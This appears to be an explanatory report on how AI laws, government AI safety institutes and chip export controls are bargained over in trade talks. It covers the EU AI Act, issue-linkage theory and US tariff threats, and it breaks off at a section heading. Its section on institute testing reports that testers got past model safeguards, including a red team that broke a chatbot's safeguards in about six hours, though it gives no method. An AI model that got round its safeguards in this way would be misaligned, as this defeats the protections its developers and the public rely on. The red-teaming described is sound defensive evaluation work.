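# AI Regulation, Safety Institutes and Export Controls in Trade Negotiations

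## Trade deals, AI rules and safety institutes

For much of the twentieth century, trade negotiations were mainly about tariffs, the taxes a country charges on goods as they cross its border. Since 2025, they have also covered the laws that bind artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and who may buy the specialised chips that run the models. Some of this bargaining happens in the same talks that settle tariffs on steel, cars and beef. Political scientists call it issue linkage when agreement on one subject depends on agreement on another.

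### Tariffs, barriers and what a signature binds

A tariff raises the price of an imported car, but it has little effect on a company that sells advertising or chatbot subscriptions from another continent, because nothing passes through customs. Such a company may instead face privacy rules, duties to remove certain content, or a digital services tax, which falls on the revenue that large online platforms earn from a country's users. Trade officials call these non-tariff barriers, a label for any rule, standard or tax, other than a tariff, that someone says hinders foreign sellers.

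Calling an AI rule a trade barrier is partly an accusation. A government that requires tests of AI models before sale will describe the requirement as public protection, while the developers' home government may see a cost that falls mainly on its own firms. Section 301, a part of US trade law, lets the US government investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs, which can fall on goods unrelated to the dispute. In 2020, the United States announced a duty on French handbags over France's digital services tax, which covers online advertising, but held off on imposing it.

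Negotiators can sign documents that differ greatly in legal force. A trade agreement binds the states that ratify it. It usually contains a procedure for disputes, and a country that breaks its terms can face lawful retaliation. It can also limit how governments may later regulate AI. For instance, a source-code clause bars them from demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of market access. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intent between governments that normally has no legal force. Ministers can sign one without a vote and drop it without breaching anything. Several US deals since 2025 are closer to memorandums than to trade agreements, even though they contain tariff rates. The general terms that Washington and London published in May 2025 cover cars, steel and beef, and include an express statement that the document is not legally binding.

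The US Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs and foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated much of the working authority to the president through statutes such as Section 301. The Office of the US Trade Representative leads negotiations, and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury often take part. The Commerce Department matters more than its rank in trade policy suggests, because its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses sensitive exports and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the US center, which tests AI models. The department has also given the center a task suited to a trade negotiator, which is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

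The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), negotiates trade agreements for all 27 member states on a mandate from their governments, and the European Parliament must consent before a binding agreement takes effect. The Commission also supervises the developers of the largest AI models under EU law, so American negotiators who want lighter supervision of those developers are already talking to the institution responsible for it. The United Kingdom has run its own trade policy since it left the EU, and its Department for Business and Trade conducts the talks. However, the UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Treasury is responsible for the digital services tax.

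### AI laws and export controls

The EU AI Act is the most far-reaching AI law in these disputes. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models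 and 7 percent for banned uses. Most companies that train models above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold are American, so the cost of compliance falls largely on them. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending goods, software or technology abroad. The United States has applied one to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than models because only a handful of firms can make the best ones, and nearly all of those firms depend on American designs or tools. A developer can sell the use of a model over the internet without shipping the underlying file, so a government that wants to deny a model to foreigners has to restrict the service as well. The US government restricted advanced models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026, and in July a cross-party committee of the British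 Parliament cited US restrictions of this kind as a sign that even an ally could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

### How a safety institute tests a model

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first, in Britain, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three months later, with two dozen researchers, the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed its functions as evaluating advanced systems, driving basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now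 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last two words follow an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported.

The UK institute cannot test every model, so it chooses which to test by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how many people will be able to use the model. In practice, it has concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones.

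Next, the safety institute needs access to the model, and for an unreleased system it has to ask the developer. Ordinary customer access is not enough. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for two versions, the one the public will use and a "helpful only" version that does not refuse requests. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, evaluators learn something about its safeguards but very little about what it knows. Safeguards also fail. In experiments before the Bletchley summit, testers got past them immediately with basic prompting. The evaluators also want regular talks with the company's own testers and guarantees that the company will not log their queries. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and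 Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that recent agreements in the United States let developers hand over models with reduced or no safeguards.

Release dates leave little time, so the UK institute writes its tests and drafts its report before the model arrives. It then tests in tiers. The lightest tier uses automated tests that staff can run in a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in a worrying area, people spend another week or two trying by hand to draw more out of the model and devising new attacks on its safeguards. The heaviest tier can last several weeks and adds full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model at length. It sometimes also includes a trial comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The institute described this system as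 an ideal it was working toward, and left open whether a light test might miss an ability that a deeper one would find.

The subjects are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own, its influence on people, and the strength of its safeguards. One cyber test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

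The AI Safety Institute shares its findings with the developer, ideally before release. In one routine test, its red team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team reports such vulnerabilities to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. Government departments also receive some of the results. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities before release because of this testing. The public sees only a selection of the findings, as the institute withholds proprietary and security-related material and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. It does not certify any model as safe, and the company alone decides whether to release it.

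### Why testing depends on consent

No British law requires developers to submit models for testing. When the government was asked in a parliamentary question in October 2025 to assess the effect of compulsory testing, the responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no assessment. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models.

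The American arrangement also rests on consent. The US center made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An executive order of 2 June 2026, number 14409, goes further for models with strong cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and participating developers are then to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The order disclaims any authority to license or pre-clear models,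 according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

Open-weight models are a large exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test the model. The US center examined one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For closed models, which include the strongest American ones, an institute abroad depends on the goodwill of foreign companies, which are subject to their own governments. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of misuse in cyberattacks, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Washington can discourage American companies from granting such access, which gives the access some value in a negotiation.

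The institutes had tried to formalise their cooperation two years earlier. On 2 April 2024 they announced an agreement to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange expert staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so neither side can enforce it. The announcement did not mention any trade terms.

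### Who has an institute, and how large they are

Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts seven institutes that followed the British one, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The New York Times adds Australia, which opened its institute in 2026, and China. Many of these institutes met through an international network that governments created in 2024 for joint testing.

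Only the British institute has much money. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy and operations teams, and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The extent of its access is less clear. The institute says it has privileged insight into how companies develop their models, but The New York Times found that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained.

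The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British sum, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate is also narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to focus its risk testing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess adversaries' AI systems.

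### From Bletchley to late 2026

For more than a year after the Bletchley summit, testing and tariffs ran on separate tracks. They began to meet in 2025.

- November 2023: governments including China's and America's agree at Bletchley Park to study AI risks together.
- April 2024: the UK and US institutes agree to test models jointly.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: the United Kingdom and the United States decline to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit.
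- February 2025: President Trump tells his trade officials to consider Section 301 cases against digital services taxes.
- May 2025: Washington and London publish the general terms of a trade deal.
- August 2025: the EU, in a joint statement on tariffs, says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.
- September 2025: the United States and the United Kingdom sign the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding that covers AI.
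- December 2025: the United States suspends that deal amid disagreements over wider trade terms.
- December 2025: Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China if the US government receives a quarter of the proceeds.
- June 2026: the US government restricts advanced models from Anthropic.
- November 2026: the Commerce Department issues a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, as Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported.

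## How linking issues changes a bargain

Britain and the United States could have settled AI cooperation without first settling their trade terms. Washington made AI cooperation conditional on trade when it suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) defines linkage broadly enough to cover both threats and offers, which work differently.

In a package deal, each side gives way on the issue it cares about less. In coercive linkage, one side threatens to penalize the other on one issue unless it concedes on another. Refusing a coercive demand can leave a government worse off than before, while refusing a package deal leaves it where it was. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. If a government raises a tariff in spring and offers in summer to lower it in return for a change in AI law, its negotiators will call this an offer and the other side will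 call it a threat.

### Why negotiators join issues

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the linkages that drew public attention in the 1970s seemed to be attempts by countries with the upper hand in one area to extend it to others. They proposed another reason to link issues, drawn from the economic theory of exchange. People trade when each prefers what the other has, and governments can do the same with policies. One government may care a great deal about car exports and rather little about a rule on data, while its partner has the opposite priorities. If they discuss both issues together, each can give way on the one it cares less about in return for a concession on the other, instead of asking for a favour.

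Adding an issue does not always help. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied how negotiators change a bargain by adding or subtracting issues and parties. A new issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of terms that every party prefers to having no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let one side gain through the use of power. Two governments may be ready to sign a tariff agreement until one insists on including an AI law that the other's parliament refuses to change. They would then do better to drop the issue.

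Adding issues to a negotiation also adds officials, information to gather and ways for one clause to upset another. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) point out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that the early theorists of linkage themselves stressed these transaction costs. They are probably high for AI. Three British departments must agree on a package that covers tariffs, the UK institute and the digital services tax before Britain can reach a deal with Washington.

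Political scientists call a linkage tactical when only bargaining advantage joins the subjects, as with beef tariffs and AI testing, and substantive when the negotiators believe the subjects affect each other. A purely tactical link probably lasts only as long as the leverage behind it. A deal that trades chip exports for safety rules in the buyer's data centres joins two parts of one problem, because developers train AI models on advanced chips. *Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) traces issue linkage to changes in what governments know and want, which lead them to redraw the boundaries of the issues. On that view, new evidence can turn a tactical link into a substantive one. If testers found that models trained on exported chips could help people make biological weapons, governments would find it hard to keep negotiating chip sales and safety rules separately.

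### A package deal in numbers

Suppose country A can cut a tariff on goods from country B, and B can loosen a rule on AI developers, most of which are A's companies. The numbers below show how much each government values each change, in arbitrary units.

| Change | Value to A | Value to B | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts its tariff | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| B loosens its AI rule | +4 | −3 | +1 |
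| Both changes | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Neither side will act without getting something in return, because A would lose 2 by cutting the tariff and B would lose 3 by loosening its AI rule. If both act, A loses 2 but gains 4, B loses 3 but gains 5, and each comes out 2 ahead.

Changing the AI rule is partly a way for B to compensate A for the tariff cut. The tariff cut by itself creates 3 units of joint value, and it could go ahead without any change in AI law if B could compensate A by more than 2 and less than 5 units in another way, such as a tariff cut of its own. Negotiators use the AI rule because A wants it changed and B can change it.

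So far the sums include only what the two governments value. Suppose the looser rule also creates a risk for people neither negotiator counts, such as residents of third countries, and the expected harm to them is 6 (for example, a 1 percent chance of damage of 600). The joint gain of 4 then becomes an overall loss of 2. Each government still gains 2, so both still sign. Any expected harm above 4 makes the package worse than no deal, and neither negotiator has much reason to look for such harm.

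All of the harm comes from the looser AI rule, which is worth minus 5 once that harm is included, while the tariff cut is still worth 3. The best outcome for everyone together would be for B to get the tariff cut by conceding something other than AI safety. One can therefore object to this package without objecting to package deals in general.

A bargain can also benefit people whose interests the negotiators did not count. When a government drops a rule that protects local companies more than it protects the public, for example, customers may get better or cheaper services. Whether an AI rule is a safeguard or a trade barrier depends on facts about the models and their risks, which trade negotiators are poorly placed to find out. Safety institutes are better placed, though they test models rather than laws.

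### Who has to agree at home

The example treats each country as a single person with settled preferences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, dropped that assumption and described international negotiation as a game at two tables. At one table, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At the other, each negotiator faces the people at home who must accept it. Putnam called their acceptance ratification, whether or not it involves a vote in parliament. If a government needs the cooperation of trade unions or its own agencies to carry out a deal, they too can refuse to ratify it. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would be ratified at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

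Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, which produced a package deal among the large Western economies. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth. The governments carried out almost all of the deal. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been unable to get it through. Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers knew that he favoured the stimulus. In Putnam's account, these changes required both foreign pressure and allies inside the governments.

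A minister who already considers an AI law too strict may welcome American pressure because it provides an argument against the colleagues who wrote the law. The American negotiators then count as a concession a change that part of the other government already hoped to make. This makes it hard to tell whether the foreign pressure or the domestic opposition caused the change, and sometimes both did.

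A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens a negotiator's bargaining position, because the other side knows how much the people at home would accept. In the package above, suppose B's parliament will approve only a deal worth at least 3 to B. The package gives B just 2, so A has to add a further concession worth 1 to B. If A loses 1 by making it, A still comes out 1 ahead and will probably agree, and B does better because its parliament demanded more. If the parliament insisted on 5, there would be no deal, because the whole package is worth only 4.

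Governments sometimes add issues to a negotiation to win more support at home. The United States has long done this in trade talks to widen domestic support for freer trade, according to Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics.

A negotiator may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Promises about AI law carry the same risk. The European Commission can propose a lighter AI Act, but the member states and the European Parliament have to pass it. Legislators must still vote on any law a deal requires, even if the deal itself is a memorandum of understanding that needs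 no vote.

### A threat in numbers

Now suppose that A offers nothing and instead threatens a tariff on B's goods unless B drops its AI rule. B would lose 5 from the tariff, and A would lose 1 because its own importers would pay more. As before, B would lose 3 by dropping the rule.

B loses 3 if it gives up the rule. If it refuses, it loses 5 if A imposes the tariff and nothing if A is bluffing. Let *p* be the probability that A carries out its threat. B's expected loss from refusing is 5*p*, so B yields if 5*p* is greater than 3, that is, if *p* is above 0.6.

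A may not want to carry out the threat, though. Once B has refused, imposing the tariff leaves A worse off by 1 and can no longer win the concession in this round. A government that cared only about this one dispute would not impose it. B's officials can foresee this, so they may put *p* well below 0.6 even if the tariff would hurt B badly.

One remedy is for A to make it harder for itself to back down. Davis (2001) noted in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* that a government that makes a threat in public will look weak at home if it backs down. She therefore expected a threat with a deadline and a list of target products to be more convincing than a vague one. If backing down would lose A's government 2 in standing, and imposing the tariff would leave it worse off by only 1, imposing the tariff becomes the better choice. A may also care about its reputation with other countries, possibly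 more than about anything it wants from B.

A government may also like tariffs for their own sake, because they raise revenue or protect its industries. Its threat to impose one is believable, but B now worries that the tariff will come even if it gives in. If the probability of that is *q*, yielding costs B 3 + 5*q*, while refusing still costs 5*p*, so B yields only if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.6. B has to believe that the tariff is likely if it refuses and unlikely if it complies, so a government that raises tariffs unpredictably weakens its own threats. For example, if A is 90 percent likely to impose the tariff after a refusal but 40 percent likely to impose it even if B complies, the difference is only 0.5 and B should refuse.

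B loses more by yielding if it expects later demands to follow. If B drops its AI rule, A learns that threats work on B and may next target its privacy law or its digital services tax. Suppose that *q* is again zero and that B expects to lose 1 from these later demands. Its loss from yielding rises from 3 to 4, so it should refuse unless *p* is above 0.8. If B expects to lose 2 from them, yielding is as bad as the tariff itself, and B gains nothing by yielding even when it is certain that A will act. Other trading partners may draw the same lesson about B. Refusing can also bring further demands, so B should count only the extra ones that yielding invites.

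The threat is also worse than the package by the governments' own count of gains and losses. If it succeeds, A gains 4 and B loses 3. If it fails and A imposes the tariff, the two countries together lose 6 and the AI rule stays in place. People outside the negotiation bear the same expected harm of 6 whether B gives up its rule as part of the package or under the threat.

### Does linkage produce agreements?

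It is harder to establish whether governments actually behave like this. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999 over farm protection, a subject on which governments are famously stubborn. Davis concluded that formally linking farm and industrial issues encouraged Japan and the EU to open their farm markets. The figures that follow are from the 2001 version of the study, which analysed 267 cases, 153 with Japan and 114 with the EU. A case was usually one product in one negotiation, such as beef in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994.

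Davis graded each case from 0 to 3 by how firmly the negotiation tied farming to other sectors. Talks about farm products alone scored 0. Bilateral or regional talks that covered several sectors without binding them together scored 1. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s scored 2, because it had a joint agenda but let countries pick among ten separate agreements at the end. The Uruguay Round scored 3, because governments had to accept or reject everything together. A few formal trade complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods also scored 3. She graded threats separately, from no threat to actual sanctions. She then estimated how each factor changed the chance of a major market opening, holding the others constant.

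| Change in the negotiation | Effect on the chance of major liberalisation, Japan | Effect on the chance of major liberalisation, EU |
|---|---|---|
| From no linkage to the strongest linkage | up 70 points | up 41 points |
| From no threat to the strongest threat | up 38 points | no significant effect |

Davis attributed the difference to who lobbies. Farmers always lobby to defend protection, while exporters of machines or cars normally have no reason to lobby over the price of rice. They gain a reason when an industrial agreement depends on a farm agreement. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body issued a single draft text covering all sectors. A Japanese business association endorsed it at once and urged the government in Tokyo to be more flexible on farming, and Japan later agreed to end its ban on rice imports. In 1998 the same government refused any concession on fish in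 Asia-Pacific talks that let each country set its own pace, and business mostly kept quiet.

American threats were much more likely to work in Japan when the governing Liberal Democratic Party was secure. With a specific threat in place, the estimated chance of major liberalisation was 15 percent when the party held 40 percent of the seats in the lower house, and 74 percent when it held 60 percent. Davis argues that a weak government cannot risk being seen to give in to foreigners, but she allows that the United States may have pressed harder when the party was strong. Even American duties of 100 percent on $300 million worth of goods did not get the EU to change its ban on hormone-treated beef or its rules on bananas.

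Part of the 70 points may come from the Uruguay Round itself rather than from linkage. Davis inferred the strength of a linkage from the type of negotiation, and most of her top-scoring cases come from that round, which differed from other talks in many ways, including the number of countries involved. The bilateral deals that the United States has made since 2025 would score only 1 on her scale, because nothing binds their parts together as firmly as the Uruguay Round did. Her account of lobbying probably applies to AI better than her numbers do. A European carmaker, for example, has little reason to care about the AI Act until a lower American car tariff depends on it.

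Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied military alliances, for which historians have recorded failed negotiations as well as successful ones. A researcher who studies only signed treaties cannot tell whether linkage helped to produce them. Governments can easily negotiate an alliance without discussing trade, so an offer of trade cooperation during alliance talks is a clear instance of linkage. Poast matched negotiations that included such an offer with similar ones that did not, and compared how often each group ended in a treaty. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

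Historians may not have recorded some offers in talks that collapsed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points. He later repeated the comparison for 1815 to 1859, before free trade agreements became a normal part of European diplomacy, and found that trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points. All of these estimates rest on very few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations in his full collection included a trade offer, and 127 of the 308 failed. The reversal around 1860 still makes sense, because an offer helps little if the other side does not want what it contains. Governments that offer AI cooperation or chips in trade talks should expect results only from partners that value them.

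Poast also found signs that trade provisions helped weak states hold their allies to a promise. The game-theory article *Linkage Politics* models this kind of linkage, where a breach on one issue is punished on another. Neither Davis nor Poast tried to measure whether the agreements were good for people who took no part in the negotiations, so their findings are not enough to judge whether linking AI rules to tariffs is wise.

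### Four tests for a trade concession

Governments change technology policy for many reasons, and a change that comes after a tariff threat may have nothing to do with it. A policy change is more likely to be a trade concession if it passes four tests:

1. A published text or an official statement ties the change to the trade negotiation.
2. The change came after the demand or threat, and the government had stood by its old policy until then.
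3. The change matches what the other side demanded.
4. Pressure at home does not explain the change by itself.

Each of these can mislead on its own. Officials may deny a concession out of pride, or announce one to get credit for something they had already planned. Many decisions made a few weeks after a threat are unrelated to it. A demand as broad as "less burdensome regulation" fits almost any policy change. Domestic pressure is the hardest to judge because foreign demands often succeed by strengthening people who already agreed with them, as Putnam found in his study of Bonn.

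Canada's withdrawal of its digital services tax in June 2025 passes all four tests. The tax fell on several of the American companies that AI rules affect, though it was not itself an AI rule. According to Zawya, it took 3 percent of a company's digital revenue from Canadian users above $20 million a year, backdated to 2022. The Canadian government expected it to raise C$5.9 billion over five years, according to PTV News' *Trump ends trade talks with Canada over tax hitting U.S. tech firms*. Washington had already requested formal dispute talks over the tax, and the first payments were due on 30 June.

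On 19 June, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne said that Canada would not pause the tax (New India Abroad). On 27 June, President Trump ended all trade talks with Canada "based on this egregious Tax" and said that he would announce a new tariff on Canadian goods within seven days (Fortune, 2025). On 29 June, hours before payments were due, Canada gave up the tax.

Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) links the decision to the negotiations in its title and says Canada made it "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement". Champagne added that withdrawing the tax would let the talks make "vital progress", according to TechRepublic's *Canada Withdraws Digital Services Tax Just Before Implementing*. Trump had broken off the talks and demanded that Ottawa scrap the tax, according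 to Q107's *Trump says U.S. terminating trade talks with Canada 'effective immediately'*. Ottawa's response matched that demand exactly. It suspended enforcement and promised a law to repeal the tax altogether, rather than offering a lower rate or a delay.

Domestic opposition may have made it easier for the Canadian government to drop the tax, but it does not explain the timing. Canadians who disliked the tax on 29 June had the same reasons to dislike it ten days earlier, when the minister was still defending the start date. A government that wanted to drop the tax for its own reasons could also have done so before the American president called it an attack on his country.

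This was coercive linkage rather than a package deal, and a rough comparison of costs helps explain why Canada gave way within two days. The tax would have brought in about C$1.2 billion a year on average. Trump never named a tariff rate, but if a new American tariff had cost Canada an illustrative C$12 billion a year, yielding would have made sense whenever the threat raised the chance of that tariff by more than about 10 percentage points. In return, Canada got a resumption of talks, with 21 July as the target for a deal, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025). It gave up the tax before the United States had promised any particular tariff rate.

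## Tariff threats against the European Union's digital and AI rules

The European Union has faced American threats over its digital laws since February 2025, but it was still fining American companies under them in July 2026. Canada, by contrast, dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks. Over the same period, the EU moved to postpone part of the AI Act, which Washington has attacked less often than the digital laws.

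### From complaint to tariff

On 21 February 2025, Trump signed *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (Federal Register, 2025), a memorandum to his treasury and commerce secretaries and his trade officials. It commits the administration to respond with tariffs when a foreign tax, fine or rule places a burden on American companies that is discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to move money or intellectual property to the foreign government or its favoured firms. A law that treats all companies alike can therefore still qualify if American officials consider its burden disproportionate.

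The memorandum told officials to build the case for tariffs but did not impose any. The Trade Representative had to decide whether to reopen Section 301 investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, including France, Italy and Spain, and to set up a channel through which American businesses could report harmful foreign rules. He and the two secretaries also had to investigate whether EU or British practices push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech. The memorandum does not mention AI, but it tells officials to consider any foreign practice that could make a company jeopardize its intellectual property, and an AI developer could try to argue that the AI Act's documentation duties do this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025) named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital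 Services Act as EU laws that would face scrutiny.

The Trade Representative also includes such complaints in the National Trade Estimate, a list of foreign trade barriers published every spring and based partly on submissions from companies. Listing a law carries no penalty, but negotiators can use the list as an agenda, and companies and members of Congress can cite it as an official document when they ask for stronger action.

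That stronger step is a Section 301 investigation, in which the Trade Representative publishes a notice, asks the foreign government for consultations and invites public comment. He then decides, normally within 12 months, whether the foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and whether it burdens or restricts American commerce. A practice can be "unreasonable" under the statute without breaking any trade agreement. If he finds against the foreign government, he may impose duties, and the statute sets no maximum rate.

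Some investigations end without any tariff being collected. In the earlier digital tax cases, the United States paused its duties for 180 days to allow global tax talks, then moved to end the cases after more than 135 countries reached an agreement in October 2021, according to a House Republican Policy Committee memo. Others lead to tariffs that stay in place under later presidents. Section 301 duties from Trump's first term still apply to about half of Chinese goods, and the Biden administration expanded them, according to the law firm McCarter & English's *The US Supreme Court Decided That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

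### What the Supreme Court did to the threat

In 2025, Trump imposed his fastest tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency. He could announce a rate on social media and have it in force within days. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs, striking down the "reciprocal" tariffs he had imposed on most countries, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

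The ruling did not affect duties under Section 301 or Section 232, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. Section 232 allows tariffs on national security grounds and is the basis for those on steel, aluminium and cars. To replace the lost tariffs, Trump first imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122, which permits such a tariff for only 150 days unless Congress extends it. WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported that as this tariff expired in July, he replaced it with Section 301 duties. The rates were between 10 and 12.5 percent for most major trading partners, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump rebuilds tariffs with new levies* (2026). The stated reason for the duties was that these countries do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour.

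Washington can still threaten Europe with tariffs, but carrying out a new threat now takes longer. A 2026 US investigation into excess factory capacity in the EU and 15 other economies took eight months to produce a proposal. Each duty also requires an official finding about a particular foreign practice, and importers can challenge that finding in court. A European commissioner about to fine an American company therefore has less reason than in 2025 to fear a tariff the following week. But once a Section 301 duty is in place, it is harder to remove than an emergency tariff was, because it has a firmer legal basis and can last for years.

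The replacement tariffs may also have weakened the threat. If European exporters pay one duty because of forced labour and another because of excess capacity, softening a digital law would not obviously remove either. Washington would then have to threaten a further tariff or offer relief from an existing one. The steel and aluminium duties are suited to such relief because the Court left them in place and the president can lower them without a new investigation.

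The ruling also unsettled deals that governments had already made. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson observed that the terms relied heavily on the president's tariff powers, so a change in those powers can upset the deals' economic balance. In July 2025 the EU had accepted a 15 percent tariff while Trump was threatening 30 percent, a rate he turned out to have no authority to impose under the emergency law.

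### Which laws Washington attacks

The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU and a very large turnover or market value. For instance, gatekeepers may not favour their own services in search rankings or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and 20 percent for repeated breaches.

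The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The maximum fine is 6 percent of turnover. American officials say the law leads to censorship, a charge they rarely make against the AI Act.

American objections to the AI Act have mostly come in speeches and letters. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that spring the US mission to the EU urged Brussels to drop a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2026, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump to complain that EU digital policies unfairly target American companies (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a trade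 investigation that would cover the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Pressure on these two laws can still affect AI products. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act on how Google must let rival AI services work with Android phones, and on whether AI chatbot providers can obtain Google's search data. That month it also began investigating Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, under the Digital Services Act. A promise to enforce these laws more gently would probably affect such cases even if the AI Act did not change.

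### The framework agreement

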